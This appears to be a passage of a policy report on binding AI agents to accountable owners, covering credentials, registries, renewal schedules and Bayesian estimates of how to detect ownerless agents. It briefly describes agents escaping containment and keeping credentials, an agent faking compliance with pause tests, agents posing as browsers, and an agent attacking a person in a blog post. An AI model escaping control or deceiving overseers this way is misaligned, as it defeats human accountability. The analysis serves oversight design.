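The baker's credential covers one agent, but an issuer could instead bind the owner to an account, a running instance, a whole system, a piece of hardware or a company.

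Accounts are the easiest way to bind an agent to an owner, because many services already verify the people who open them. They are also close to what most organisations do now. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys and the rest let them use credentials meant for human staff. If ten agents share a key and staff abandon one agent, the organisation can't cancel its access without cutting off the other nine.

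A running instance is one copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. Binding each instance gives the most precise record, but a busy system may start thousands of them, some lasting only seconds. Companies already handle this scale inside their own networks with SPIFFE, an open standard that automatically gives each running program a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues consider it mature, but note that it only authenticates the running program and doesn't guarantee what that program will do next. Its identifiers are also of little use outside the networks of the operator that assigned them and any partners that have agreed to accept them.

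A whole system can be bound to the company that runs it. For example, OpenAI signs the web requests its ChatGPT agent makes, so that a website can tell them from an impostor's. The signature identifies OpenAI, which would then have to work out which customer sent the agent. Such a binding does not help with an open-weight model, because people unknown to the developer run their own copies.

Hardware is harder to copy. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to a security chip that holds a key installed by the manufacturer, which nobody can extract. Getting a thousand hardware-backed identities would then require buying a thousand devices. Agents without such a chip could still register, at a lower level of trust. The scheme is one author's experimental draft, submitted in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards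 body, and is not an adopted standard.

Drake mainly wants to prevent mass-produced fake identities and let agents build lasting reputations, and the resulting design is poorly suited to finding ownerless agents. Human operators are "accommodated but not required". Drake compares an identity to a birth certificate, which nobody can revoke. The registry can disable an agent's link to a particular device, and an optional nickname lapses if nobody renews it, but the identity itself is permanent, so an agent whose owner had died would keep it.

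The chip could still help in another scheme. If the baker's agent kept its private key in the chip, a copy of the agent on another machine would not have the key. The issuer would still need to check the baker separately.

### Binding agents to a company: the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose binding agents to a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

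The A-corp's designers intend it to provide both thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a human. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting them into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. The designers want thick identity because owners cannot supervise every decision, so the law will sometimes need to penalise the agent itself, for instance by taking money it would otherwise use.

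They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one would not work, even if the court picked the right one. The law would then do better to treat them as a single agent. With copies of an AI model, it is often unclear which of these situations applies.

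Thin identity is the easier of the two to provide. Anyone forming an A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. A registry would give the A-corp an identifying number and store its public keys. The owner would hand the master private key to a managing AI, which could then do anything the A-corp was legally allowed to do.

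The managing AI could also issue tokens, which work like the courier-booking credential. In one example, "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" lets one copy of an assistant inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. The registry could publish such limits, so a seller could see, for example, that a key may commit the A-corp to up to $10,000 until a certain date.

The law would treat an action as the A-corp's if and only if it carried the A-corp's certificate. This is stricter than the rule for employers, who can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job. An A-corp could not use this defence for a sub-agent, because the sub-agent would have no separate legal existence.

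The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit partly because it would encourage people to register. Courts could still reach an owner's personal assets if, for example, the owner had given the A-corp too little money to cover its risks, mixed its funds with their own, or ordered the wrongdoing.

Arbel and colleagues think the scheme will work only if the law places duties on both sides of a transaction. An agent taking economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and present its credentials, and businesses and platforms would have to verify them. Anyone presenting a fraudulent credential could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would apply only in riskier areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

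Thick identity is supposed to emerge without any official deciding which AIs belong together. A managing AI needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are. If it gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend all of these resources on something else. The managing AI therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Managers will make mistakes, but Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and disappear.

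This argument comes from economic theory, and no A-corps exist to test it on. Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation offers evidence about whether penalties would influence agents, but not about whether agents would sort themselves into coherent companies. Detecting ownerless agents requires only thin identity, so it doesn't depend on this part of the argument.

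A more serious problem for detection is that an AI holds the master key. A valid certificate shows that the A-corp authorised an action, but the human owner may know nothing about it. Tokens can expire, but the managing AI can issue new ones. The A-corp is meant to outlast the agents that run it, and it would presumably continue after its owner lost interest in it. The registry could go on listing a dead owner until somebody recorded a change. Requiring the human owner to confirm the registration periodically would largely fix this.

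Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also borrows from company law but would make registration voluntary, with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration brings the legal protections in return for details about the agent. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to offer cover, and expects the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without a government mandate.

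*Law at the Speed of AI* lists the deployer only from the standard level up, so a basic entry might show that an agent exists but not who answers for it. The bond at the full level would help victims even after an owner had disappeared, though it would not stop the agent.

Werbach also disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about the technology. Werbach would keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single body controls. Arbel and colleagues prefer an ordinary government-backed register. They want owners to be visible to the state, whereas blockchain systems tend to be designed for anonymity and to work without the state. For detection, Arbel and colleagues' mandatory registration is the better choice because coverage has to be high.

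### Renewal as a test that the owner still exists

Revocation works only if somebody notices that something is wrong. In the furniture shop's case, the issuer cancelled the credential because it learned that the shop had closed. If the shopkeeper had died and nobody had told the issuer, the bookkeeping agent could have kept presenting a valid credential. A credential with an expiry date ends unless the owner renews it, even if the issuer never learns that the owner has gone.

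How soon a credential expires after its owner disappears depends on how often owners have to renew. If owners always renew on the last possible day, the delay ranges from almost nothing, when an owner disappears just before the deadline, to the full renewal period, when an owner disappears just after renewing. If owners are equally likely to disappear at any point, the average delay is half the renewal period.

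| | 30-day renewal | 365-day renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before an abandoned agent loses its credential | 30 days | 365 days |
| Average delay | 15 days | 182.5 days |
| Abandoned agents with a valid credential at any moment, if owners abandon 1,000 a year | About 41 | 500 |
| Renewals per agent each year | About 12 | 1 |
| Responsible owners who miss at least one deadline in a year, if 1% miss any given deadline | About 11% | 1% |

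A week's grace after each deadline would add seven days to all four delays. It would also keep some of the responsible owners in the last row from losing their agents' credentials through forgetfulness.

The graduate student's forgotten flight-watching agent started sending spam after eight months. Its credential would still have been valid under annual renewal, but under 30-day renewal it would have lapsed long before, unless a reminder had prompted the student to renew it or, better, to switch the agent off.

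This works only if the owner renews the binding in person. Many websites renew their security certificates automatically, as SPIFFE does with its short-lived credentials, but automatic renewal shows only that the software is still running. An agent that can read its owner's email could click a renewal link itself, so the issuer would need to require something the agent cannot access, such as a fingerprint scan on the owner's phone.

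An issuer could combine the two kinds of renewal. The agent's software would automatically fetch a new credential every few hours, which would limit the damage from a stolen key. But the issuer would stop supplying new credentials if the owner had not confirmed the binding within the last 30 days.

Companies are more difficult because an administrator might approve hundreds of renewals at once without knowing what the agents do. A company's annual filing shows that the company exists, but not that anyone there is looking after a particular agent. It would be safer to make a named employee responsible for each agent and require a replacement when that person leaves.

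Even then, an expired credential does not shut an agent down. An abandoned agent on a prepaid server can keep running until it needs something from a counterparty that checks credentials.

### Standards and law in late 2026

The technical standards available in 2026 cover parts of the baker's purchase. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and found that none covered an agent's identity from registration to accountability for its actions. They rated only SPIFFE and a related IETF effort as ready for use. SAML, an older standard for logging in to company systems, failed outright because it is designed for a person using a web browser.

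The Agent Payments Protocol probably comes closest to an owner binding. The user signs a mandate, and the agent presents it to payment services as proof that the user authorised the purchase. *Law at the Speed of AI* says the protocol takes steps towards a verifiable chain of authority leading back to a human, but that each mandate covers only one purchase and its payment. The agent itself is not registered, so a merchant has no lasting record to check the next time the agent appears.

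Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks, gives each agent a card listing its skills and provider. The provider fills in its own name, and signing the card is optional. The card can also stay online after someone has withdrawn the agent's authority.

The World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard format for the credential, which lets a counterparty check the issuer's signature and whether the issuer has revoked the credential. The standard doesn't specify who may issue credentials or what legal authority they carry. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites another report's finding that the formats are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists. The lack of a trusted issuer seems a bigger obstacle than any missing software, because a supplier can't rely on a credential from an issuer it doesn't know, even if the signature is valid.

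Governments have mostly built identity systems for people and companies. The European Union's digital identity wallet can hold a verified claim about a person's legal mandate, and Singapore's Corppass identifies businesses. Australia's Digital ID Act covers only individuals. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that no digital identity framework in force as of November 2026 covered AI agents. Most agents probably also fall outside the European register of high-risk AI systems.

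No law in the United States, Singapore or Japan appears to require every agent to carry an owner binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in it. They also reported in April that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. Singapore issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Japan's AI law imposes no legally binding obligations.

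China and Vietnam have taken steps toward identity systems for agents or other software. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer and how it was deployed, and a Chinese standards committee has begun work on identity codes for agents. Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law on electronic identification in October. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the draft would give software, applications and digital services electronic identities that could be linked to the identity of their owner or lawful manager.

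## What a missing binding shows

No country yet requires every agent to carry an owner binding, so in late 2026 an agent without one most likely has an owner who never registered it. If more owners registered their agents, a missing binding would be stronger evidence that an agent has no owner. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how common registration would have to be for that evidence to be useful.

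### How coverage changes the odds

Suppose that 10 million agents are running and 100 of them are ownerless. Of those 100, 90 have no binding and ten still present a valid one. Bindings cover 95% of the agents with owners, so about 500,000 of those agents have no binding either. If a web host meets an unbound agent and knows nothing else about it, the probability that the agent is ownerless is 90 in about 500,090, which is about 0.018%, or one in 5,600.

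Bayes' rule splits the calculation into two parts:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Before the check, the odds that an agent is ownerless are 100 to 9,999,900, or roughly 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is the share of ownerless agents that lack a binding, divided by the share of owned agents that lack one. At 95% coverage it is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. A missing binding then raises the odds to only about 18 to 100,000, although a ratio of 18 would be strong evidence in most settings. At 99.99% coverage the ratio is 90% ÷ 0.01% = 9,000, and the odds rise to about 9,000 to 100,000, a probability of about 8%.

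| Coverage | Owned agents without a binding | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unbound agent is ownerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 5,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018% |
| 95% | About 500,000 | 18 | 0.018% |
| 99% | About 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | About 10,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | About 1,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 99.999% | About 100 | 90,000 | 47% |

Nearly all of the improvement has to come from registering more ordinary users. If every ownerless agent lacked a binding, instead of 90% of them, the likelihood ratio at 95% coverage would rise only from 18 to 20. Cutting the unregistered share of owned agents from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ratio from 18 to 180. The ten ownerless agents that have valid bindings would still be a problem, because they pass the check at any level of coverage.

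An 8% probability is too low to justify shutting an agent down, but it may justify investigating it. If each unbound agent takes 20 minutes to investigate, one person would need about 360 hours, or nine weeks, to check them all at 99.99% coverage, and more than 80 years at 95% coverage.

The figure of 100 ownerless agents is invented, and nobody knows the real number. If 10,000 of the 10 million agents were ownerless, the probability that an unbound agent is ownerless would be 1.8% at 95% coverage and 90% at 99.99%. Because this probability is lower when ownerless agents are rare, the check would be least useful as an early warning.

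Checking the same agent repeatedly adds little, because an agent whose owner never registered it will fail every check for the same reason. It would help more to ask for bindings where ownerless agents are relatively common and nearly all other agents are registered. Suppose 20,000 agents rent powerful servers in a given month, and 50 of them are ownerless, including 45 without a binding. If the hosts' own rules bring coverage among the rest to 99.5%, about 100 owned agents lack a binding, and an agent without one has about a 31% chance of being ownerless. A host should therefore care more about coverage among its own customers than among all agents.

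### Why voluntary adoption falls short

At 99.99% coverage, only about 1,000 of the 10 million agents can have owners and be unregistered. A single firm that left 10,000 agents unregistered would account for ten times that number.

Adoption is still far below this level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agent products from their public materials. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signs its web requests. Seven publish a stable name and a list of network addresses that a website could check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. One in 30 is a poor estimate of coverage because some products have far more users than others. But if coverage were about 3%, a missing signature would be almost worthless as evidence, because the likelihood ratio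 would be about 1.03 even if every ownerless agent lacked a signature.

Companies that support signing do not always use it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser among those that do not use Web Bot Auth, the emerging standard for signing agents' requests. It adds that agents that do use the standard can choose when to sign.

Websites currently often treat agents that identify themselves worse than agents that do not. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched the same pages from 4,705 popular sites under different names at nearly the same moment. When their program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it, compared with 5.7% when it used the name of an invented research bot. In a smaller comparison, 61% to 69% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same program identified itself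 as Chrome. The paper links this incentive to hide an agent's identity to one AI company's reported switch to a generic browser name.

Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetching tool to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. Sites can verify the real tool because its requests come from an address that Anthropic publishes, and it retrieved 77% of the pages. This suggests that many sites block requests more because the claimed identity is unproven than because the requests come from an agent, which is encouraging for owner bindings. For now, though, the benefit goes to companies that own recognisable addresses. People who build agents with open frameworks or for research have no such address, so they gain most by pretending to be a browser. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests partly because any operator could use them.

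A security measure can spread without a central mandate. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became normal after browsers and search engines pressed for it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, also made the necessary certificates free and automatic. Bindings could spread similarly, but website owners had little reason to avoid HTTPS, whereas some agent owners want to stay hard to trace. If 1% of agents belong to such people, voluntary coverage cannot exceed 99%. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues also accept that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, and value them mainly as a way to learn what later rules should require.

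Compulsory registration would not guarantee 99.99% either. If 1% of owners miss each 30-day renewal and take a day to renew, about 3,300 of the 10 million agents have a lapsed credential at any moment, more than three times the 1,000 that 99.99% allows. A grace period would remove most of these cases.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a closed workshop the institute held for lawyers, technologists and former officials. The participants thought the industry was unlikely to agree quickly on good practice, and that probabilistic attribution might become essential. A missing binding could be evidence for such an attribution, alongside the agent's behaviour.

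### Telling agents from people and ordinary software

The calculation so far applies only when the host knows its customer is an agent. Often it does not, and people have no agent credentials to show. Suppose that 100 million people use the same services as the 10 million agents. If the services cannot tell people from agents, then even at 99.99% coverage, the probability that a customer without a credential is an ownerless agent is less than one in a million. If they recognise every agent but mistake 1% of people for agents, they wrongly flag a million people, and the probability rises only to about 0.009%, half the figure for 95% coverage with perfect recognition.

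Websites can already recognise agents that use a browser, at least under controlled conditions. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded how six agents, human visitors and three conventional crawlers connected to a test website and used its pages. A simple classifier labelled every visitor correctly, but it was much less reliable early in a visit. After three requests, it scored just over 60% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

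Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students, who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a purpose-built site. The students moved the mouse across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button. Several agents pasted or filled in whole passages at once, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys.

A classifier trained on this behaviour scored 0.999 out of 1 on tasks it had already seen. On a task it had not seen, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80, though adding details of the browser raised the score to at least 0.93. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers these scores, so they may exaggerate the difficulty of telling agents from people. But the main test included only about 110 human sessions, too few to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, which would be far too high at the scale of the example above. The agents also did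 not try to look human, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race once they do.

Tools in everyday use appear weaker. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers free controls for blocking AI bots. When Wang and colleagues turned them on, only one of the seven agents failed to complete the tasks. That agent, Manus, appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself, which an ownerless agent is unlikely to do.

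A host that sells servers through a programming interface sees no mouse or keyboard activity, and many of its customers are ordinary programs, such as a script that rents extra machines when a shop's website gets busy. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues observe that a counterparty that expects only agents could demand an ID before any dealings, but one that also serves traditional software would struggle to do so. Traditional programs have no such IDs, and extending the system to all of them may be infeasible. As a stopgap, the paper suggests tests like CAPTCHAs, which would work only if agents behave differently from both people and other bots.

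Crawlers that collect training data made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to a report by the security company HUMAN Security cited in Fortune (2026), so most of this traffic does not come from agents. An agent can also write a conventional program and have it place an order, which makes agents even harder to distinguish from conventional programs.

Credentials do not show whether a language model is involved either, because a simple script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. This hardly matters for finding ownerless agents, since the host wants to know who is responsible for the customer. A host could therefore ask every automated customer for a binding, whether or not it contains a model. This is more realistic for sellers of computing power, who already give each customer an account and access keys, than for a news site that anyone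 can read.

Another approach is to give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. It could be an interface built for agents, with fewer limits than the one for people. Everything that used it would have to show a binding, so a missing one would be easy to notice. But an agent without a binding could use the human entrance instead. Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that the chance to steer agents towards such channels might not last, because agents had trouble using websites designed for people but might soon overcome it. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study completed every task.

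### Flagging and refusing

A counterparty that meets an unbound agent can serve it and report it, or refuse to deal with it. Reporting is useful only if a missing binding is reasonable evidence that the agent is ownerless, which depends on the coverage figures above. Refusal doesn't require that inference, because a host can decide to serve only customers who show a binding, much as a car-hire firm requires a driving licence without suspecting that people who lack one are criminals.

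If every counterparty refused agents without a binding, then at 95% coverage they would turn away about 500,000 agents with owners to stop 90 without them. Many of those owners would then register, because their agents would be useless otherwise. Quietly reporting the agents to an authority would give owners much less reason to register. Refusal might therefore be needed for a while to raise coverage enough for reports to be useful.

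If a refusal rule exempts people, the host still has to tell them apart from agents. Otherwise, anyone who wants the service has to prove who they are. Banks already work this way, and a seller of large amounts of computing power plausibly could. For a shop selling thermostats, the rule would inconvenience many people for very little benefit.

Parts of the web have already adopted refusal by default, though for commercial reasons. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe in *Content Independence Day, one year on* how Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers on all new sites unless the site's owner chose otherwise. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and a similar company, Akamai, served 49% of the sites in their study but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI agents. A requirement to show a binding could spread quickly if a few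 such companies adopted it.

If an agent is mistakenly refused at hundreds of sites without explanation, its owner may not know whom to ask. Sites whose published instructions to bots did not forbid on-demand AI fetchers accounted for 88% of the refusals those fetchers met. Chen and colleagues also found that about a tenth of sites refused any program that was not a full browser, even when it identified itself as Chrome, so some refusals have nothing to do with identity.

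*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests milder responses: services could slow down unidentified agents, or require IDs only where an agent could do a lot of damage, for example by moving large sums of money. *Visibility into AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, suggests leaving access open and letting compliance affect the user's legal liability instead. That would give ordinary owners a reason to register without locking anyone out. An ownerless agent has nobody to hold liable, so this approach would help with it only by making the remaining unbound agents fewer and more suspicious.

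### Who would be wrongly flagged

The same groups of owned agents would repeatedly lack a binding and fail the check, so the owned agents without a binding would not be a random 5% of the total.

People who run open-weight models on their own machines are one example. A company that serves agents to millions of customers can attach credentials automatically, but a hobbyist has to find an issuer and install the software. Chan and colleagues warn that such users might have to choose between losing access to services and moving to a commercial provider, and they suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. A commercial provider might keep intrusive logs or perform badly in the user's language, and pushing everyone towards a few certified providers would concentrate power in those companies.

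Researchers would have similar trouble. They often run unusual programs for only a few weeks, and sometimes they need to see how a site treats an unknown visitor, which they couldn't do if a credential identified them. For their study, Chen and colleagues had to send requests under names they had not registered.

Some people could register but have good reasons not to. A whistleblower might use an agent to sort leaked documents, or a woman hiding from a violent former partner might use one to look for a flat. Both take responsibility for their agents and can stop them, but don't want a record that connects the agent to their legal name.

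Others may have no suitable issuer. For example, a pharmacist's ordering agent might have a sound local credential that a supplier abroad would reject because the pharmacist's government runs no identity scheme that foreign suppliers recognise. If regulators in rich countries chose the list of acceptable issuers, coverage could be low in whole countries while the global figure was high. A missing binding would then be much weaker evidence that an agent from one of those countries was ownerless, and an investigator who applied the global figure would accuse innocent people there far too often.

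Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and argue that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation. The same caution should apply to a missing ID. Anyone whose agent is flagged should at least have a quick way to show that somebody is in charge of it, such as pausing it on request.

### Anonymity

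The privacy objection applies even when the check works perfectly. To create a binding, somebody has to collect the owner's identity, and thieves might steal that record or a government might demand it. An agent that carries the same identifier everywhere also leaves a trail, which Chan and colleagues compare to the cookies that let advertisers follow people between websites. A personal assistant's trail could reveal its owner's health, travel and politics. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing and unpopular ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

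Ball replies by separating speech from access to powerful resources. He would allow anonymous social-media accounts, but probably not anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing or anonymous orders of synthetic DNA. A platform could still confirm that an account belongs to a real person without learning which one.

This division suits the detection of ownerless agents fairly well, because they all need computing power, and asking for bindings there would leave most ordinary browsing and posting alone. But it would miss some harmful agents and affect some private users. MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a volunteer in a blog post, did its damage through speech and needed only a modest machine of its own. People who distrust the large AI companies may need to rent a powerful server to run a private model, and a rule about computing power would then also regulate what they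 can say in private. The extent of both problems depends on how much computing counts as large-scale. A lower threshold would catch more agents but also more private users, and a high threshold will miss more agents as small models improve.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that links an agent to its user's existing account, such as a newspaper subscription, without revealing who the user is. Websites can adopt the scheme one at a time, which makes it easier to introduce but also means that agents without a token would remain common for years.

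Hiding the owner's name probably helps detection, because more people will register if a shop cannot see who they are. But an owner binding still requires that somebody can trace the agent. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that lets a website distinguish wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a specific sender. This protects privacy better than a fixed reference number, because websites could not combine their records to follow one agent. However, a website that cannot tell which agent made a request cannot ask an issuer to contact the agent's owner, or to cancel the agent's credential if the owner has gone.

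That somebody is usually the issuer. Even when the owner's name is hidden from shops, the issuer knows it, and a government may be able to compel the issuer to reveal it. Independent courts may make this tolerable, as they do when internet providers hand over a customer's details in a criminal investigation. Where the courts are not independent, some responsible owners will refuse to register, with good reason. Their agents will remain unbound, as will the agents that nobody owns.

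## Agents that show a valid binding but have no responsible owner

Some ownerless agents will pass the check, because a valid binding does not prove that an agent still has a responsible owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar weakness in current protocols. They can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly granted that authority.

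| How it happens | What the check returns | Who gets the blame at first | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner dies, dissolves or leaves | Valid until somebody misses a renewal | The owner's family or the company's liquidator | Renewal in person, and news of deaths and closures reaching the issuer |
| Somebody steals the credential and its key | Valid until the issuer revokes it | The victim of the theft | The victim reports it and gets a new key |
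| An agent escapes and keeps its credential | Valid until the old owner notices | The old owner | The old owner has it revoked |
| A person lends their name for money | Valid for as long as that person renews it | The person who lent the name | Tests of whether that person can stop the agent |
| A shell company has no assets or real controller | Valid for as long as the company stays registered | The company, then its directors | Verified controllers, and compulsory capital or insurance |
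| A lax issuer signs without checking | Valid wherever counterparties trust that issuer | Whoever the record names, who may not exist | Audits, and counterparties withdrawing their trust |

### When the owner has gone or lost control

Renewal deadlines limit how long a credential can outlive its owner. An issuer could shorten that time by checking its list of owners against registers of deaths and company closures. Until it did, people would blame whoever handled a dead owner's affairs for the agent's actions. For example, a daughter might get a bill for servers ordered by an agent she has never heard of, though she could clear her name with a death certificate.

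Records go out of date even when the owner is alive. In November 2025 Companies House, the UK's company registrar, began requiring directors and the people who control companies to prove their identities. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. These numbers are small compared with the 12 million appointments the registrar has verified, but an investigator who wrote to one of those addresses might wrongly conclude that the owner had disappeared.

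When a thief uses a stolen key, the victim gets the blame and, under the A-corp proposal, might also have to pay. Read strictly, the rule that Arbel and colleagues propose for certificates makes the A-corp responsible for whatever the thief does. This would give owners a strong reason to guard their keys, but it seems too harsh without an exception for thefts they report promptly.

Theft does less damage if each agent has its own credential, which the issuer can cancel without affecting the others. Somebody has to notice the theft first, though. A monthly list of purchases, like a card statement, would help the owner spot it, but the issuer would have to record where the agent shops to produce one.

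An escaped agent might keep using its old owner's credential. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had carried a credential in the company's name, it would have stayed valid until somebody there noticed. Blaming the old owner is fairer in this case than in a theft, because the owner was responsible for keeping the agent contained. The problem is also easier to correct, since the owner still exists and presumably wants the agent stopped. Keeping the private key in a security chip would stop copies of the agent from using the credential.

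### Lent names and empty companies

A person who lends their name to someone else is harder to detect, because the person and the documents are genuine and neither side wants to report the arrangement. Banks call such people money mules, meaning account holders who let somebody else move money through their accounts, often for a fee.

A person who lends their name might still count as the agent's owner. If a man takes £200 to register an agent, but can switch it off and accepts responsibility for what it does, he is its owner, however little interest he takes in it. More often, he would probably have no control over it and no money to pay for any damage it caused. In the lawsuit Cowen and Pearson imagine, the victims sue the man and recover very little, and he has nobody to sue in turn, because the agent that used his account has no legal existence.

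An issuer could ask the person named as an agent's owner to pause it, then repeat the request later without warning. If the person couldn't pause the agent, the issuer would have good reason to refuse or cancel its credential. A successful pause would be weaker evidence of control, since the agent might cooperate to keep its credential. The issuer could also look for people who claim responsibility for an implausible number of agents.

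The credential may lead to a shell company that has no money and nobody in charge. Cowen and Pearson mention the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's disputed argument that existing law already allows software to run a company with no human members. Company registers may not help much in finding the owners. Arbel and colleagues note that the formation papers for a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming need not name its owners, and that the federal government currently exempts companies created in the United States from reporting their owners.

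Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines a person with significant control under British law as someone who owns or controls a company. That includes anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions without formally owning anything. An agent registry could adopt a similar definition. If an agent ran the company by itself, the applicant could not truthfully name a human who controls it, so the registry should refuse the application.

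Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents would set up large numbers of companies, because each one costs money to register and makes the business harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Cowen and Pearson are less confident, since an ownerless agent may have no internal operations for the extra companies to disrupt. It would still have to pay the registration fees, and a minimum capital requirement for each company would be a stronger deterrent.

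A lax issuer would undermine all these checks. Colliander (2026) reports in *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* that people had been able to register UK company directors under names such as Donald Duck. A counterparty could stop accepting a lax issuer's credentials, but would then also turn away every honest owner the issuer had signed for. Cowen and Pearson expect capable agents to be better than companies at finding favourable jurisdictions, so one careless issuer that many sellers trust could attract much of the demand for false bindings, a problem similar to that of false flags in shipping.

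Issuers can make invented owners less likely by checking applications against other records. Companies House gained access to the UK's National Fraud Database in September 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database*).

### How many company directors may be false

The British reform offers some evidence of how many false names a register can hold. A company cannot file its annual confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity, so the filing works much like a credential renewal that the owner must complete in person. Colliander reports that the number of companies failing to file the statement has more than doubled since the checks began.

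*Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by the software company Shareflo, examines how much of this increase comes from false directors. It covers more than 3 million active private companies. On 1 September 2026, 52,397 of them were materially overdue, had not been similarly late a year earlier, and had at least one director who was a person, not a company. By 19 September, 13,401 had resolved the problem. For 5,321 of the 38,996 still overdue, there was evidence that every director had verified their identity elsewhere. The other 33,675, about 1.1% of the companies studied, had at least one director with no such evidence.

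Shareflo suggests that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. A sharp rise in delays of one to twelve months supports this, since short delays, which may reflect ordinary disorganisation, rose only modestly. But a quarter of the original group caught up within 18 days, so many directors were just slow. Others may be ill, abroad or about to close the company. The figure of 33,675 therefore probably overstates the number of companies with invented directors.

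As a count of companies with no responsible person behind them, this figure could be too high, because a company with an invented director usually has a real person hiding behind it. It could also be too low, because an identity check does not catch someone who lends their own name and can show a genuine passport. These figures don't show how common lent names are.

Enforcement has just begun. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November 2026 and that another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. That is a good result for a company register, but far below the coverage that would make a missing agent binding strong evidence. The first prosecutions over identity verification ended in September with fines for three directors (Young, 2026,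 *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*), or about one director for every 11,000 companies on Shareflo's list.

Banks' long record of checking customers' identities is also discouraging. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which found that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds. The figure is old and measures money seized rather than mules identified, and a bank may well identify a mule after the money has gone. Still, it suggests that these checks have not stopped criminals from using the banking system.

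False bindings mainly reduce how many ownerless agents the method can find. The earlier example had 10 million agents, 100 of them ownerless, and 99.99% coverage. If ten of the 100 have valid bindings, an agent without one has about an 8% chance of being ownerless. If 50 have valid bindings, half of the ownerless agents pass every check, but the chance for an agent without a binding falls only to about 5%, so a missing binding is still worth investigating.

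### Whether registration catches only law-abiding agents

Cowen and Pearson concede that registration would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". They defend registration with Rajagopalan's argument that if lawful providers refuse to serve unregistered agents, "the cost of operating outside it rises with every provider that complies".

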